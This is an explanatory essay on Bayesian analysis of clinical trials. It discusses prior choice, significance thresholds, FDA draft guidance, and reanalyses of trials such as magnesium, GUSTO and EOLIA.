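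Neither side's Bayes factor accounts for how improbable precognition was to begin with. In 1950, Good proposed a way to think about this, which *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) explains. Each time someone who claims extrasensory perception correctly guesses a random digit, the odds that the claim is true rise tenfold. If you would still think luck was more likely after three correct guesses in a row, your prior odds must be below 1 in 1,000. Most scientists would want far more than three, so even the Bayes factors that Bem preferred might not convince them.

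New data settled the matter. Lakens reports that direct replications have consistently found no precognition, and he attributes Bem's results partly to p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting those that give significant results. Using a Bayes factor instead of a p-value does not correct for p-hacking.

### Lowering the threshold to 0.005

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and dozens of co-authors, including James Berger, proposed requiring p below 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". Their main argument was the one in the table above. At p = 0.005, the evidence against the null can reach about 14 to 1, which most people would call strong.

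Among the 1,000 treatments in Simon's calculation, the 0.05 threshold gave 125 significant results, of which 45, or 36%, were false. A threshold of 0.005 would give 4 or 5 false results. If the trials stayed the same size, power would fall from 80% to 50%. About 8% of significant results would then be false, but researchers would miss 50 of the 100 good treatments instead of 20. Keeping the power at 80% would take about 70% more patients in each trial.

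Lakens and many colleagues replied in the same year that researchers should justify the threshold for each study, given what is at stake. Wrongly concluding that a cheap, harmless treatment works does far less harm than missing a cure for a fatal disease. Lakens admits in his later piece that people rarely agree about how much such errors matter, and he compares the fixed thresholds of different fields to speed limits, which are crude but workable. For example, particle physicists require five standard deviations, and the FDA has usually asked for two successful trials.

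Held and colleagues argue for a stricter threshold without assuming an exact null. They find the sceptical prior that is just strong enough to make the 95% credible interval touch zero, then ask whether the observed effect would have surprised someone who held that prior. If not, the sceptic has no reason to change their mind. The effect is surprising enough only when z exceeds 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.0056.

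Two quite different arguments lead to a threshold of roughly 0.005, which is some support for using it as a default for surprising claims from studies of ordinary size, but it can't be right for every study. Wetzels and colleagues warned that if psychologists adopted a stricter threshold and enlarged their samples to meet it, some results below the new threshold would also be weak evidence. With τ equal to σ, a result at p = 0.005 favours the null once there are more than about 2,600 observations, and many online experiments and medical databases are far larger than that.

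## Where priors come from, and what they do to false positives

The width of the prior decided several of the disputes over exact nulls, and Bayes' theorem does not determine that width. Most trialists avoid the problem by choosing a prior that adds very little information. *A systematic review of sample size determination in Bayesian randomized clinical trials* (Marks, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined 164 randomised trials whose main analysis was Bayesian. About 40% used a non-informative prior and 27% a weakly informative one. Only 14% used a prior with substantial outside information, and 5% used a sceptical one. In 10% of the trials, neither the report nor its supplement gave the prior, so readers cannot interpret the posterior.

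### Flat on which scale?

A flat prior is flat only on the scale the analyst chose, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose we know nothing about a death rate and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Doctors often work instead with the odds of death, which are the death rate divided by the survival rate. Odds between 0 and 1 correspond to death rates between 0 and 50%, so they have a probability of 50%. Odds between 1 and 2 correspond to rates between 50% and 66.7%, so they have a probability of 16.7%. Odds between 2 and 3 have a probability of 8.3%. The flat prior on the death rate therefore strongly favours low odds.

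Combining two flat priors can produce a prior that isn't flat. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, consider a trial with a flat prior on the response rate in each arm. The implied prior on the difference between the arms is a triangle with its peak at zero and a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. It assigns a 64% probability to a difference of more than 20 points in either direction. Few drugs that reach large trials change the response rate that much, so Sokolova and colleagues object to calling such priors uninformative.

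The choice hardly matters with 400 patients, as in the invented trial, but Spiegelhalter warns that it can matter a great deal when events are rare. If none of ten patients dies, a flat prior on the death rate gives an estimate of 8.3%, and Jeffreys's prior gives 4.5%. A prior that is flat on the log odds gives no usable posterior.

### Sceptics, enthusiasts and experts

Spiegelhalter constructs a sceptical prior by centring it on zero and giving a 5% probability to a benefit at least as large as the one the trial's designers hope to detect. An enthusiastic prior is centred on the hoped-for effect and gives a 5% probability to harm. Neither prior has to describe a real person's beliefs. If the designers of the invented trial hoped for 8 points, both priors would have a standard deviation of 8/1.645, or 4.9 points.

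Researchers can also build a prior by asking experts what they believe. Sokolova and colleagues prefer asking about what experts can observe, such as the response rate at a given dose, to asking about a model's coefficients. They cite an analysis of the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The analysts gave a two-thirds probability to a failure rate above one half at 55°F, and the same probability to a rate below one half at 75°F. They then calculated what these beliefs implied about the coefficients.

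Spiegelhalter describes two British cancer trials that used both kinds of prior. They tested CHART, a schedule that gave radiotherapy three times a day for twelve consecutive days. Before the lung cancer trial, the researchers surveyed eleven clinicians. On average, the clinicians expected CHART to raise two-year survival from 15% to about 25%, and saw a 10% chance that it had no benefit. Their average opinion contained as much information as a trial with 74 deaths. Cancer specialists who had declined to take part were much more doubtful. The sceptical prior, which followed the 5% recipe, was equivalent to a trial with 110 deaths.

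The table shows the results the trial's monitoring committee saw each year. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in the two arms die over time, and a value below 1 favours CHART.

| Year | Deaths | Hazard ratio | Sceptic's hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 1993 | 192 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1994 | 275 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1995 | 379 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1996 | 444 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

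The ordinary estimate moved steadily towards 1, while the sceptic's estimate barely changed. In 1993 the p-value was already 0.001, but the committee let the trial continue. If the trial had stopped then, doctors would have read that CHART cut the death rate by 37%, but the final figure was 24%.

Kass and Greenhouse, who tried 84 priors on the ECMO data, coined the term "community of priors" for the range of opinions an analysis should take into account. Spiegelhalter accordingly uses Bayesian analysis to show what people with different starting opinions should conclude from the data. A trial's result ought to persuade even a reasonable person who expected the opposite. In the second CHART trial, in head and neck cancer, the hazard ratio was 0.95, and even with the clinicians' optimistic prior, the probability of a worthwhile improvement was only 8%.

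This works well when the data lead people with different priors to similar conclusions. When they don't, someone still has to decide whose prior to use. That problem recurs in the arguments over EOLIA and over GUSTO, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

Earlier trials are an obvious source for a prior, but they can mislead. Between 1984 and 1992, eight trials tested intravenous magnesium in patients with suspected heart attacks. Of the 1,816 patients given magnesium, 115 died, compared with 171 of the 1,801 who did not receive it. In 1993 three cardiology researchers called the treatment "effective, safe, simple, and inexpensive" in the title of an article. ISIS-4, a trial of about 58,000 patients, reported in 1995 a death rate of 7.6% with magnesium and 7.2% without.

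Julian Higgins and Spiegelhalter reanalysed the trials in 2002 and concluded that a sceptical prior would have tempered the early enthusiasm, but only in an analysis that let the effect of magnesium differ from trial to trial. For example, a sceptic might give 95% probability to an odds ratio (the odds of death on magnesium divided by the odds without it) between 0.8 and 1.25.

| Analysis of the eight early trials | Odds ratio without the prior | Sceptic's odds ratio | Sceptic's probability of benefit |
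|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect in every trial | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.86) | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) | 98% |
| Effect differs between trials | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.89) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.10) | 85% |

If the effect is the same everywhere, the eight trials act as one large trial and convince even the sceptic. If it varies, the average effect is much less certain. Its standard error on the logarithmic scale nearly doubles, from 0.13 to 0.24, and the prior counts for more. The sceptic then ends up unsure, with an interval that includes the ISIS-4 result of 1.06. (These figures treat the estimated variation between trials as known. A full Bayesian analysis would leave the sceptic less certain still.)

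Some cardiologists objected that patients in ISIS-4 had received magnesium too late. A further trial, MAGIC, gave it early to about 6,200 high-risk patients and in 2002 reported death rates of 15.3% with magnesium and 15.2% with placebo. The early results were most likely due to a mixture of chance and the tendency of small trials with unremarkable results to go unpublished.

Magnesium is a good example of what a sceptical prior can do, but people chose it because they already knew the sceptics were right. A sceptic with equally firm doubts about ECMO for newborns would have been slow to accept a treatment that saved lives. To know whether sceptical priors help in general, we need to test them on many trials chosen without regard to their outcomes.

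### A prior from 23,551 trials

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected such a set from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, the leading collection of reviews of medical evidence. They used the z-value of one main result from each of 23,747 randomised trials. Later work used 23,551 of them.

As in the empirical Bayes analysis of the four hospitals, the spread of the results gives information about the true effects. A z-value is the true effect in units of the standard error, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a mixture of four bell curves centred on zero to the z-values, then subtracted 1 from each curve's variance to remove the noise.

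In the median trial, the true effect was 0.84 standard errors, which gives 13% power, although most designers aim for 80% or 90%. Van Zwet and colleagues attribute the gap to small treatment effects rather than miscalculation. The usual calculation gives high power against an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller one. As a result, a trial that just reaches significance typically exaggerates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

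An analyst can use this distribution as a prior for a new trial. The table applies this prior, and another based on a narrower set of trials, to the invented trial.

| Prior | Estimated benefit (points) | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8.0 | 96.6% |
| 178 phase 3 placebo-controlled trials | 6.9 | 95.5% |
| All Cochrane trials | 5.0 | 91% |
| Sceptical | 3.6 | 89% |

In Andrew Gelman's *Bayesians moving from defense to offense*, a blog post about this work, van Zwet estimates that the Cochrane prior roughly halves the average squared error, which is about as good as doubling the number of patients in every trial. The simulation in *Meta-analysis with a single study* shows a somewhat smaller gain, with the typical error falling from 0.38 to 0.29 and the squared error by a factor of 1.7. Among the significant results, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 90% of the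 time and the Bayesian ones 95%. These are frequentist measures of accuracy, so a frequentist has reason to take the gain seriously. Like any shrinkage, though, the prior makes estimates worse for the few treatments with very large effects.

Deciding whether a new trial belongs with the others is harder. Van Zwet and colleagues expect objections from both schools. A frequentist may want error rates for repetitions of this trial, and a Bayesian usually knows something more specific than how medical trials turn out on average. The table shows how much the choice of comparison trials matters. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) selected the 178 late-stage trials, and its prior divides an estimate at the edge of significance by only 1.15. The invented drug's estimated benefit is 5.0 or 6.9 points, depending on which trials it resembles.

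A commenter on Gelman's post raised a different worry, that shrinkage penalises outsiders. If a researcher runs a better study to challenge the accepted view, shrinkage pulls the result back towards what earlier, weaker studies found. Van Zwet replied that an analyst can include the study's quality as prior information, but that others may not be convinced it is better. In that case, he said, treating it like any other trial is a reasonable start. His reply seems right as a default for readers, who often know little about a trial beyond its published result. It is less persuasive for a regulator who has the full protocol and data.

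Selective publication could also distort the prior. If trials with small effects go unpublished, the true effects look more varied than they are, and the prior shrinks new estimates too little. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the 23,551 z-values and found them compatible with no such selection or a limited amount of it.

### How often a useless drug would succeed

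A prior centred on zero makes it harder for a drug to be declared a success, while a prior built from a favourable earlier trial makes it easier. Suppose the doctors in the invented trial will declare success if the probability that the drug reduces deaths exceeds 97.5%, and that their prior is centred on a benefit of 8 points with a standard deviation of 4. These doctors are much less optimistic than the enthusiast who expected 20 points.

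The posterior standard deviation is 2.95 points, as it was for the sceptic, so success requires a posterior mean above 1.96 × 2.95, or 5.8 points. If x is the observed benefit, the condition is

(0.0524 × x + 0.0625 × 8) / 0.1149 > 5.8

which holds when x is above 3.1 points. If the drug does nothing, the observed benefit will exceed 3.1 points by chance in 24% of trials, because 3.1 is only 0.72 standard errors from zero. The same steps give the other rows.

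| Prior | Observed benefit needed (points) | Success if the drug does nothing | Success if it prevents 8 deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 3.1 | 24% | 87% |
| Flat | 8.6 | 2.5% | 45% |
| All Cochrane trials | 11.1 | 0.5% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 12.7 | 0.2% | 14% |

The 24% depends on how confident the enthusiast is. With Spiegelhalter's recipe, which has a standard deviation of 4.9, it would be 12%. The narrower prior used for the 24% gives a 97.7% probability of benefit before the first patient enrols, so the drug passes the test unless the trial counts against it.

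A frequentist will say that a 24% Type I error rate disqualifies the design. A Bayesian will answer that this rate applies only if the drug does nothing, and the prior contains evidence that it does something. The more relevant figure may be the share of declared successes that are false, which depends, as in Simon's calculation, on how effective the tested drugs really are.

| What the tested drugs are like | False successes, enthusiastic prior | False successes, flat prior |
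|---|---|---|
| True effects follow the enthusiastic prior | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| True effects follow the sceptical prior | 17% | 5% |
| 90% do nothing and 10% prevent 8 deaths per 100 | 71% | 33% |

The enthusiastic prior is an excellent choice in the first row, where it lets 79% of drugs succeed, compared with 46% under the flat prior, and almost none of the extra successes are false. It is a very bad choice in the last row. The Type I error rate is the same in every row, but it measures what happens if the earlier evidence was wrong, which regulators have good reason to ask about after the magnesium trials. A design that borrows evidence should therefore report both the Type I error rate and the share of successes that are false.

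The doctors could bring the false positive rate back to 2.5% by raising the threshold from 97.5% to 99.7%, but this is a poor compromise. Success would then require an observed benefit of 8.6 points, the same as with the flat prior, so the earlier evidence would no longer affect whether the drug succeeds.

### The FDA's two answers

In draft guidance published in January 2026, the FDA accepts both ways of judging a trial. In each, the company declares success if the probability that the treatment effect exceeds a minimum *a* is greater than a threshold *c*. The two ways differ in how the company and the agency choose *c*.

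Under the first approach, trial designers set *a* to zero for a superiority trial and choose *c* to keep the one-sided Type I error rate at or below 2.5%. In complicated designs, finding *c* requires simulation. The FDA suggests this approach for trials that use Bayesian methods to adapt as they go, or that have non-informative priors. According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), most Bayesian trials at the FDA so far have used it.

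The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine is the best-known example. Its rule required the probability that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases to be above 99.5% at interim analyses or above 98.6% at the final one. The designers chose these thresholds to keep the overall Type I error rate at 2.5%. The prior for the vaccine group's share of all cases had a mean of 41%, which corresponds to an efficacy of 30%, and carried only as much weight as 1.7 cases. The trial recorded 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the prior moved the estimated share only from 4.7% to 5.1%. Any sensible method would have reached the same conclusion.

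Under the second approach, the company and the FDA agree on a prior that accurately summarises what they know and interpret the posterior directly. If the probability of benefit is 98%, the chance that the drug is ineffective is 2%, and they decide whether that is low enough for the disease. The FDA considers this approach suitable for trials that borrow outside data. It advises against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows, calling it "philosophically inconsistent" to assume no effect when the prior assumes one. It suggests replacing error rates at fixed effects with averages over plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and the proportion of successful trials in which the drug works.

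The guidance also allows a third approach, in which *c* depends on the harm from approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one. This is close to what Lindley wanted, but Marks and colleagues found no trial that had used that harm to set its sample size.

In the final-stage trial of Rebyota, 126 of 177 patients (71.2%) who received the product stayed free of *C. difficile* infection for eight weeks, compared with 53 of 85 (62.4%) on placebo. On its own, that 8.8-point difference has a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The planned Bayesian analysis borrowed data from an earlier trial, in which placebo patients had done worse. It estimated a difference of 13.1 points (95% credible interval 2.3 to 24.0) and a 99.1% probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. The threshold for success was about 97.5%, so the borrowed data turned an inconclusive trial into a successful one. Borrowing was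 reasonable if the two trials studied the same effect in similar patients. Both tested the same product against placebo, which is a much stronger basis for borrowing than a comparison with old records.

The FDA recommends discounting less similar data. In its example, a drug already works in adults, and without a discount the adult results alone could meet the success criterion for children, whatever the trial in children found. One method, the power prior, counts each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. If the enthusiastic prior for the invented drug came from an earlier trial, counting its patients at half weight would cut the Type I error rate from 24% to 8% and power from 87% to 67%. Spiegelhalter cites a case in which analysts gave a trial of 176 people the weight of 10. He also notes the main objection, that nobody has a clear way to work out the right fraction.

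Other methods use the data to decide how much to discount the prior. A mixture prior, for example, might give half its weight to the enthusiastic prior and half to a vague one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. The weight on the enthusiastic prior then rises to 79% if the trial shows an 8-point benefit and drops to 9% if it shows an 8-point harm. But the weight also rises slightly, to 58%, if the trial shows no difference, because a trial of 400 patients is too small to show that a prior is moderately overoptimistic. The Type I error rate is again about 8%.

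The FDA also wants companies to fix the prior in advance, list the evidence they left out and show that they did not pick only favourable studies. Spiegelhalter quotes David Cox's remark that nothing in the theory requires choosing a prior before seeing the data, but Cox saw dangers in choosing it afterwards. Drug companies have an obvious incentive to choose it afterwards.

The FDA asked for comments on its guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), by 13 March 2026, and still labels it a draft in its summary. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that commenters broadly supported it. Two industry groups, PhRMA and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, feared that the paperwork would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods, and wanted the FDA to say plainly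 that the methods are not just for children and rare diseases. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked for more care in borrowing data from adults, because adult results may apply to a teenager but not to a small child.

BIO also asked the FDA to specify when a company must calibrate to the Type I error rate and when it may choose not to. The draft describes situations that suit each approach but leaves the choice in a particular trial to negotiation. For a design like the enthusiast's, that choice determines whether the drug needs an observed benefit of 3.1 points or 8.6.

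## Two trials whose conclusions were disputed on Bayesian grounds

Rebyota's trial succeeded because its analysis borrowed data. In 1995 two researchers in Montreal used borrowed data for the opposite purpose, to argue that doctors should hesitate to act on GUSTO, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs with a p-value of 0.001. In 2018 researchers reanalysed EOLIA, a trial of ECMO in adults, and argued that ECMO probably does save lives, although the trial's result had missed statistical significance. Both reanalyses used Bayes' theorem, but most of the change in each trial's conclusion came from bringing in other data, asking a different question or moving the threshold for success.

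### GUSTO and the trials before it

The GUSTO trial randomly assigned 41,021 people with heart attacks to one of four treatments. Two used streptokinase, a drug made from bacteria. A third used t-PA (tissue plasminogen activator), an enzyme that blood vessels make naturally, and the fourth combined the two drugs. Hively's *Discover* magazine article *The Mathematics of Making Up Your Mind* gives the price of a treatment as about $1,530 for t-PA and $220 for streptokinase.

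Within 30 days, 6.3% of the patients on t-PA alone had died, compared with 7.3% on streptokinase. The difference was almost exactly one death prevented per 100 patients, which the investigators had defined as the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

Doctors were soon arguing about whether such a benefit was worth the price, a dispute that did not require Bayesian statistics. Friedman, Chelluri and colleagues begin *Thrombolytic therapy for acute myocardial infarction*, an exchange of letters from February 1994, by complaining about the manufacturer's marketing and the drug's "small survival advantage". BioCentury's *Point-counterpoint on GUSTO* (1994) reports a debate that May, in which critics said that giving either drug faster and to more patients mattered more than the choice between them. In the same debate, the trial's investigators defended its design and interpretation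 in *Holding GUSTO up to the light* (Lee, Califf and colleagues, 1994).

Brophy and Joseph (1995), in *Placing Trials in Context Using Bayesian Analysis*, raised a different objection. Two earlier trials, GISSI-2 and ISIS-3, had compared the drugs in about 48,000 patients and found no clear difference.

| Trial | Deaths on streptokinase | Deaths on t-PA | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
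|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISSI-2 | 929 of 10,396 (8.9%) | 993 of 10,372 (9.6%) | +0.64 | 0.40 |
| ISIS-3 | 1,455 of 13,780 (10.6%) | 1,418 of 13,746 (10.3%) | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| GUSTO | 1,473 of 20,173 (7.3%) | 652 of 10,343 (6.3%) | −1.00 | 0.30 |

A minus sign means fewer deaths on t-PA. The counts come from Brophy and Joseph's paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the same formulas as for the invented trial.

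Doctors disagreed about how far the earlier results applied to GUSTO. Its investigators had given t-PA on a faster, "accelerated" schedule and had used the anticoagulant heparin more aggressively. ISIS-3 had used a slightly different form of t-PA. Brophy and Joseph therefore let readers choose how much weight to give each earlier patient, as in a power prior.

| Weight of the earlier trials | Probability that t-PA reduces deaths | Probability that it reduces deaths and nonfatal strokes combined |
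|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 24% |
| 10% | 98% | 94% |
| None | 99.95% | 99.8% |

They also calculated the probability of a benefit of at least 1 percentage point, the investigators' own standard. This probability was negligible when they gave the earlier trials full or half weight. With GUSTO alone, it was 48% for deaths and 36% for deaths and strokes combined. The second figure was lower because t-PA seemed to cause slightly more strokes. They concluded that the clinical superiority of t-PA remained uncertain and advised restraint in adopting it.

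Hively told *Discover*'s readers that the chance of clinical superiority was "at best 50-50", and that it dropped rapidly to negligible for anyone who gave the earlier trials any credence. As he explained, GUSTO's estimate fell almost exactly on the 1-point threshold, so the true benefit was about as likely to be below it as above it. He was less careful when he said that t-PA might do better in 999 of 1,000 repeat trials. The 99.95% is the probability that the true difference favours t-PA. A repeat trial would add its own chance variation, so with a flat prior, t-PA would come out ahead in about 990 of 1,000 repeats of the same size.

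### The pooling calculation

The 17% is surprising given Brophy and Joseph's own prior. The earlier trials together favoured streptokinase by a little over 0.1 points, which gave t-PA about a 31% chance of being better. GUSTO then favoured t-PA by 1 point, so the posterior mean should have moved towards t-PA. Instead it moved further towards streptokinase, to 0.20 points in its favour, and the chance that t-PA was better fell from 31% to 17%.

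A calculation from the deaths in their table suggests how this happened. Add up each drug's patients across the three trials, as if they had all taken part in one large trial:

streptokinase: (929 + 1,455 + 1,473) / (10,396 + 13,780 + 20,173) = 3,857 / 44,349 = 8.70%

t-PA: (993 + 1,418 + 652) / (10,372 + 13,746 + 10,343) = 3,063 / 34,461 = 8.89%

Streptokinase is ahead by 0.19 points, with a standard error of 0.20, which gives t-PA a 17% chance of being better. Counting each earlier patient as half a patient raises that chance to 45%, and counting each as a tenth raises it to 98%. These probabilities are within a percentage point of the published figures.

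Adding the trials this way is misleading because they differed in both death rate and the proportion of patients on each drug. Death rates were about 7% in GUSTO and 10% in the earlier trials. In GUSTO, twice as many patients received streptokinase as t-PA, while in the earlier trials the split was even. As a result, 45% of the streptokinase patients came from the trial with the lower death rate, but only 30% of the t-PA patients did.

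If the drugs were equally good, with a death rate of 7% for both in GUSTO and 10% for both in the earlier trials, the combined death rates would still be 8.6% on streptokinase and 9.1% on t-PA. This distortion would make streptokinase appear to prevent about 5 more deaths per 1,000 patients than t-PA.

This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which merging groups reverses or distorts a comparison that holds within them. *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat* (Altman and Deeks, 2002) examines how the paradox can mislead reviewers who combine trials to work out how many patients doctors must treat to help one. *Is Pooling Fooling?* (Senn, 2015) distinguishes naive pooling of patients from pooling the comparisons made within each trial. This distinction is general, but it applies directly to GUSTO.

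It is better to compare the drugs within each trial and then average the three differences, weighting each by its precision. The precisions are 6.2 for GISSI-2, 7.4 for ISIS-3 and 11.0 for GUSTO, which add up to 24.6.

combined difference = (6.2 × 0.64 + 7.4 × (−0.24) + 11.0 × (−1.00)) / 24.6 = −0.36 points

standard error = 1 / √24.6 = 0.20 points

Before rounding, the combined difference is 1.79 standard errors below zero, so t-PA has a 96% probability of being better. The probability of a benefit of at least 1 point is below 0.1%, because 1 point is more than three standard errors from the estimate. For the other weights, we multiply the precision of the earlier trials by 0.5 or 0.1 and repeat the calculation.

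| Weight of the earlier trials | Brophy and Joseph: t-PA reduces deaths | Compared within trials: t-PA reduces deaths | Compared within trials: by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 96% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 99% | 3% |
| 10% | 98% | 99.9% | 33% |
| None | 99.95% | 99.95% | 50% |

No choice of weight in the table now makes streptokinase the likelier winner. Strokes weaken the case for t-PA but do not reverse it. For deaths and nonfatal strokes combined, comparing within trials at full weight gives t-PA an 86% chance of being better, where Brophy and Joseph reported 5%. (This uses 1,530 events for streptokinase in ISIS-3, the sum of the deaths and strokes in their table. The table's own total of 1,596 seems to be a misprint, since 1,530 reproduces their 5%.)

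Their conclusion about a 1-point benefit holds up much better. Anyone who gives the earlier trials at least half weight should still think such a benefit unlikely. But Hively's "negligible" is too strong for someone who gives them little weight, because at 10% weight the chance of that benefit is still one in three.

Hively also reports that Brophy personally thought t-PA had a 5 or 10% chance of being clinically superior. In the same passage, he suggests that the drug might save one extra life in every 250 patients. That difference of 0.4 percentage points is close to the 0.36 from comparing within trials, but it is hard to reconcile with a published analysis in which t-PA was probably the worse drug.

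### Did t-PA work equally well in all three trials?

The 96% figure depends on the assumption that the true difference between the drugs was the same everywhere. The data cast doubt on this, because if it were true, the three estimates would differ this much only about 0.5% of the time. The accelerated schedule is an obvious possible reason for the variation. Later reviews of clot-dissolving drugs listed accelerated t-PA separately from the slower schedules, which had done no better than streptokinase.

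A hierarchical model can allow for such differences, as it did for the four hospitals. A standard formula estimates the standard deviation of the true effects across trials at 0.74 points. Given that value, the average benefit of t-PA across trials like these is 0.23 points, and the probability that the average favours t-PA is 69%. But a doctor in 1995 who could use GUSTO's schedule would want to know the effect in GUSTO. The model shrinks that estimate from 1.00 to 0.89 points and gives a 99.9% probability of some benefit and a 35% probability of a benefit of at least 1 point.

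Three trials provide little information about how much effects vary. If the standard deviation were 0.3 points instead, the probability of some benefit in GUSTO would still be above 99%, but the probability of a benefit of at least 1 point would fall to 8%. The doubt was therefore mainly about the size of t-PA's benefit.

Brophy has since argued for this type of model himself. In a 2025 editorial, *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials*, Brophy and Gelman criticise the standard analysis of PLATO, a trial of the heart drug ticagrelor in 43 countries. That analysis assumed that baseline risks and treatment effects were the same in every country, an assumption they call "implausible". The standard analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.84 with p below 0.001, while their hierarchical model gave 0.90, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.10. Adding up patients across GUSTO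 and the earlier trials also assumes that baseline risk was the same in every trial.

### What changed the reading of GUSTO

A Bayesian analysis of GUSTO's data alone changes the result very little. With a flat prior, the probability that t-PA was better is 99.95%, which is one minus half the p-value, as is usual with a flat prior.

The new threshold mattered much more. The probability that t-PA prevents any deaths at all is 99.95%, but the probability that it prevents at least one death per 100 patients is only about 50%. A frequentist who asked about the same threshold would be equally unsure. GUSTO's 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the claim that the benefit exceeds 1 point has a severity of about 0.5. Hively himself remarks that a non-Bayesian could have worked this out.

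The earlier trials also mattered, with or without a prior. An ordinary meta-analysis that assumes one common effect gives a p-value of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.76 points to a harm of 0.04. A frequentist who accepted that assumption would have withdrawn the claim of significance. Neither the threshold nor the extra data can explain the fall from 96% to 17%, which came from adding up patients across trials.

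Brophy and Joseph note that Diamond and colleagues had reached the same cautious conclusion with a Bayesian test of an exact null, which asks yet another question. Brophy and Joseph also point out that doctors in GUSTO knew which drug each patient was getting, and that 9.5% of t-PA patients had bypass surgery, compared with 8.5% on streptokinase. If the extra operations saved lives, part of the 1-point difference in mortality was not due to the drug, and no calculation from the death counts could correct for that.

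The 1-point threshold is of limited use for choosing a drug because a hospital that weighs costs against deaths needs the expected number of deaths, as with the invented drug. At Hively's prices, t-PA costs $1,310 more per patient, or about $131,000 per death prevented on GUSTO alone and about $360,000 with the earlier trials at full weight. Leaving strokes aside, a hospital willing to pay $500,000 to prevent a death would choose t-PA in both cases, even though the chance of a 1-point benefit is 50% on GUSTO alone and almost zero with the earlier trials included. If the hospital believed the pooled death rates, it would refuse t-PA even if both drugs cost the same.

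Doctors' choice of drug varied by country rather than by anyone's prior. Hively reports that most American doctors gave t-PA, while most in Canada and Europe gave streptokinase. Joseph suggested to him that Americans worried more about being sued if they did not use the drug rated best in the literature. In wealthy countries, emergency angioplasty, which opens the blocked artery with a balloon, later replaced both drugs as the preferred treatment for patients who could get it in time, so the choice between t-PA and streptokinase mattered much less.

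### EOLIA

Adults with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) have lungs so inflamed that a ventilator may be unable to supply enough oxygen. The EOLIA trial tested whether starting ECMO early would save the most severely ill of them. In the trial, 124 patients received early ECMO and 125 received conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue if they deteriorated. After 60 days, 35% of the ECMO group and 46% of the control group had died. The relative risk, the ECMO group's death rate divided by the control group's, was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.04, p = 0.09).

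The investigators had planned the trial to detect a fall in deaths from 60% to 40%, and they stopped it early for futility. They reported, correctly, that deaths were not significantly lower with early ECMO. One editorial concluded from this that routine ECMO was not superior to using it as a rescue treatment, while another concluded that it "probably has some benefit".

Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, calculated the probability that the treatment reduces deaths. They used five priors representing a range of opinion and others derived from three earlier studies. They expressed the strength of each opinion as the size of an imaginary earlier trial.

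| Prior | Imaginary or actual evidence | Relative risk (95% credible interval) | Any benefit | Relative risk below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | Almost none | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 18% |
| Strongly enthusiastic | 100 patients, relative risk 0.67 | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) | 99% | 22% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, relative risk 0.78 | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 8% |
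| Sceptical | 100 patients, relative risk 1.0 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.07) | 93% | 5% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, relative risk 1.0 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 0% |
| Earlier studies, full weight | Three studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 48% |
| Earlier studies, half weight | Three studies | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) | 99% | 40% |
| Earlier studies, quarter weight | Three studies | 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98) | 98% | 36% |

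Goligher and colleagues got these figures by simulation, but we can check most of the strong sceptic's row by hand. On the logarithmic scale, EOLIA's relative risk is −0.274 with a standard error of 0.1625, so its precision is 37.9. The strong sceptic's prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, so its precision is 44.4.

posterior mean = 37.9 × (−0.274) / (37.9 + 44.4) = −0.126, a relative risk of 0.88

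posterior standard deviation = 1 / √82.3 = 0.11

The posterior mean is 1.15 standard deviations below zero, so the probability of a benefit is about 87%, close to their 88%. Although the prior has slightly more weight than the trial, this sceptic still concludes that ECMO probably helps.

### How large a benefit?

"Any benefit" includes a relative risk of 0.99, which would not justify such a demanding treatment. The last column of the table uses the relative risk EOLIA's planners hoped for, 0.67. No prior makes an effect that large more likely than not. Even with the earlier studies at full weight, its probability is only 48%.

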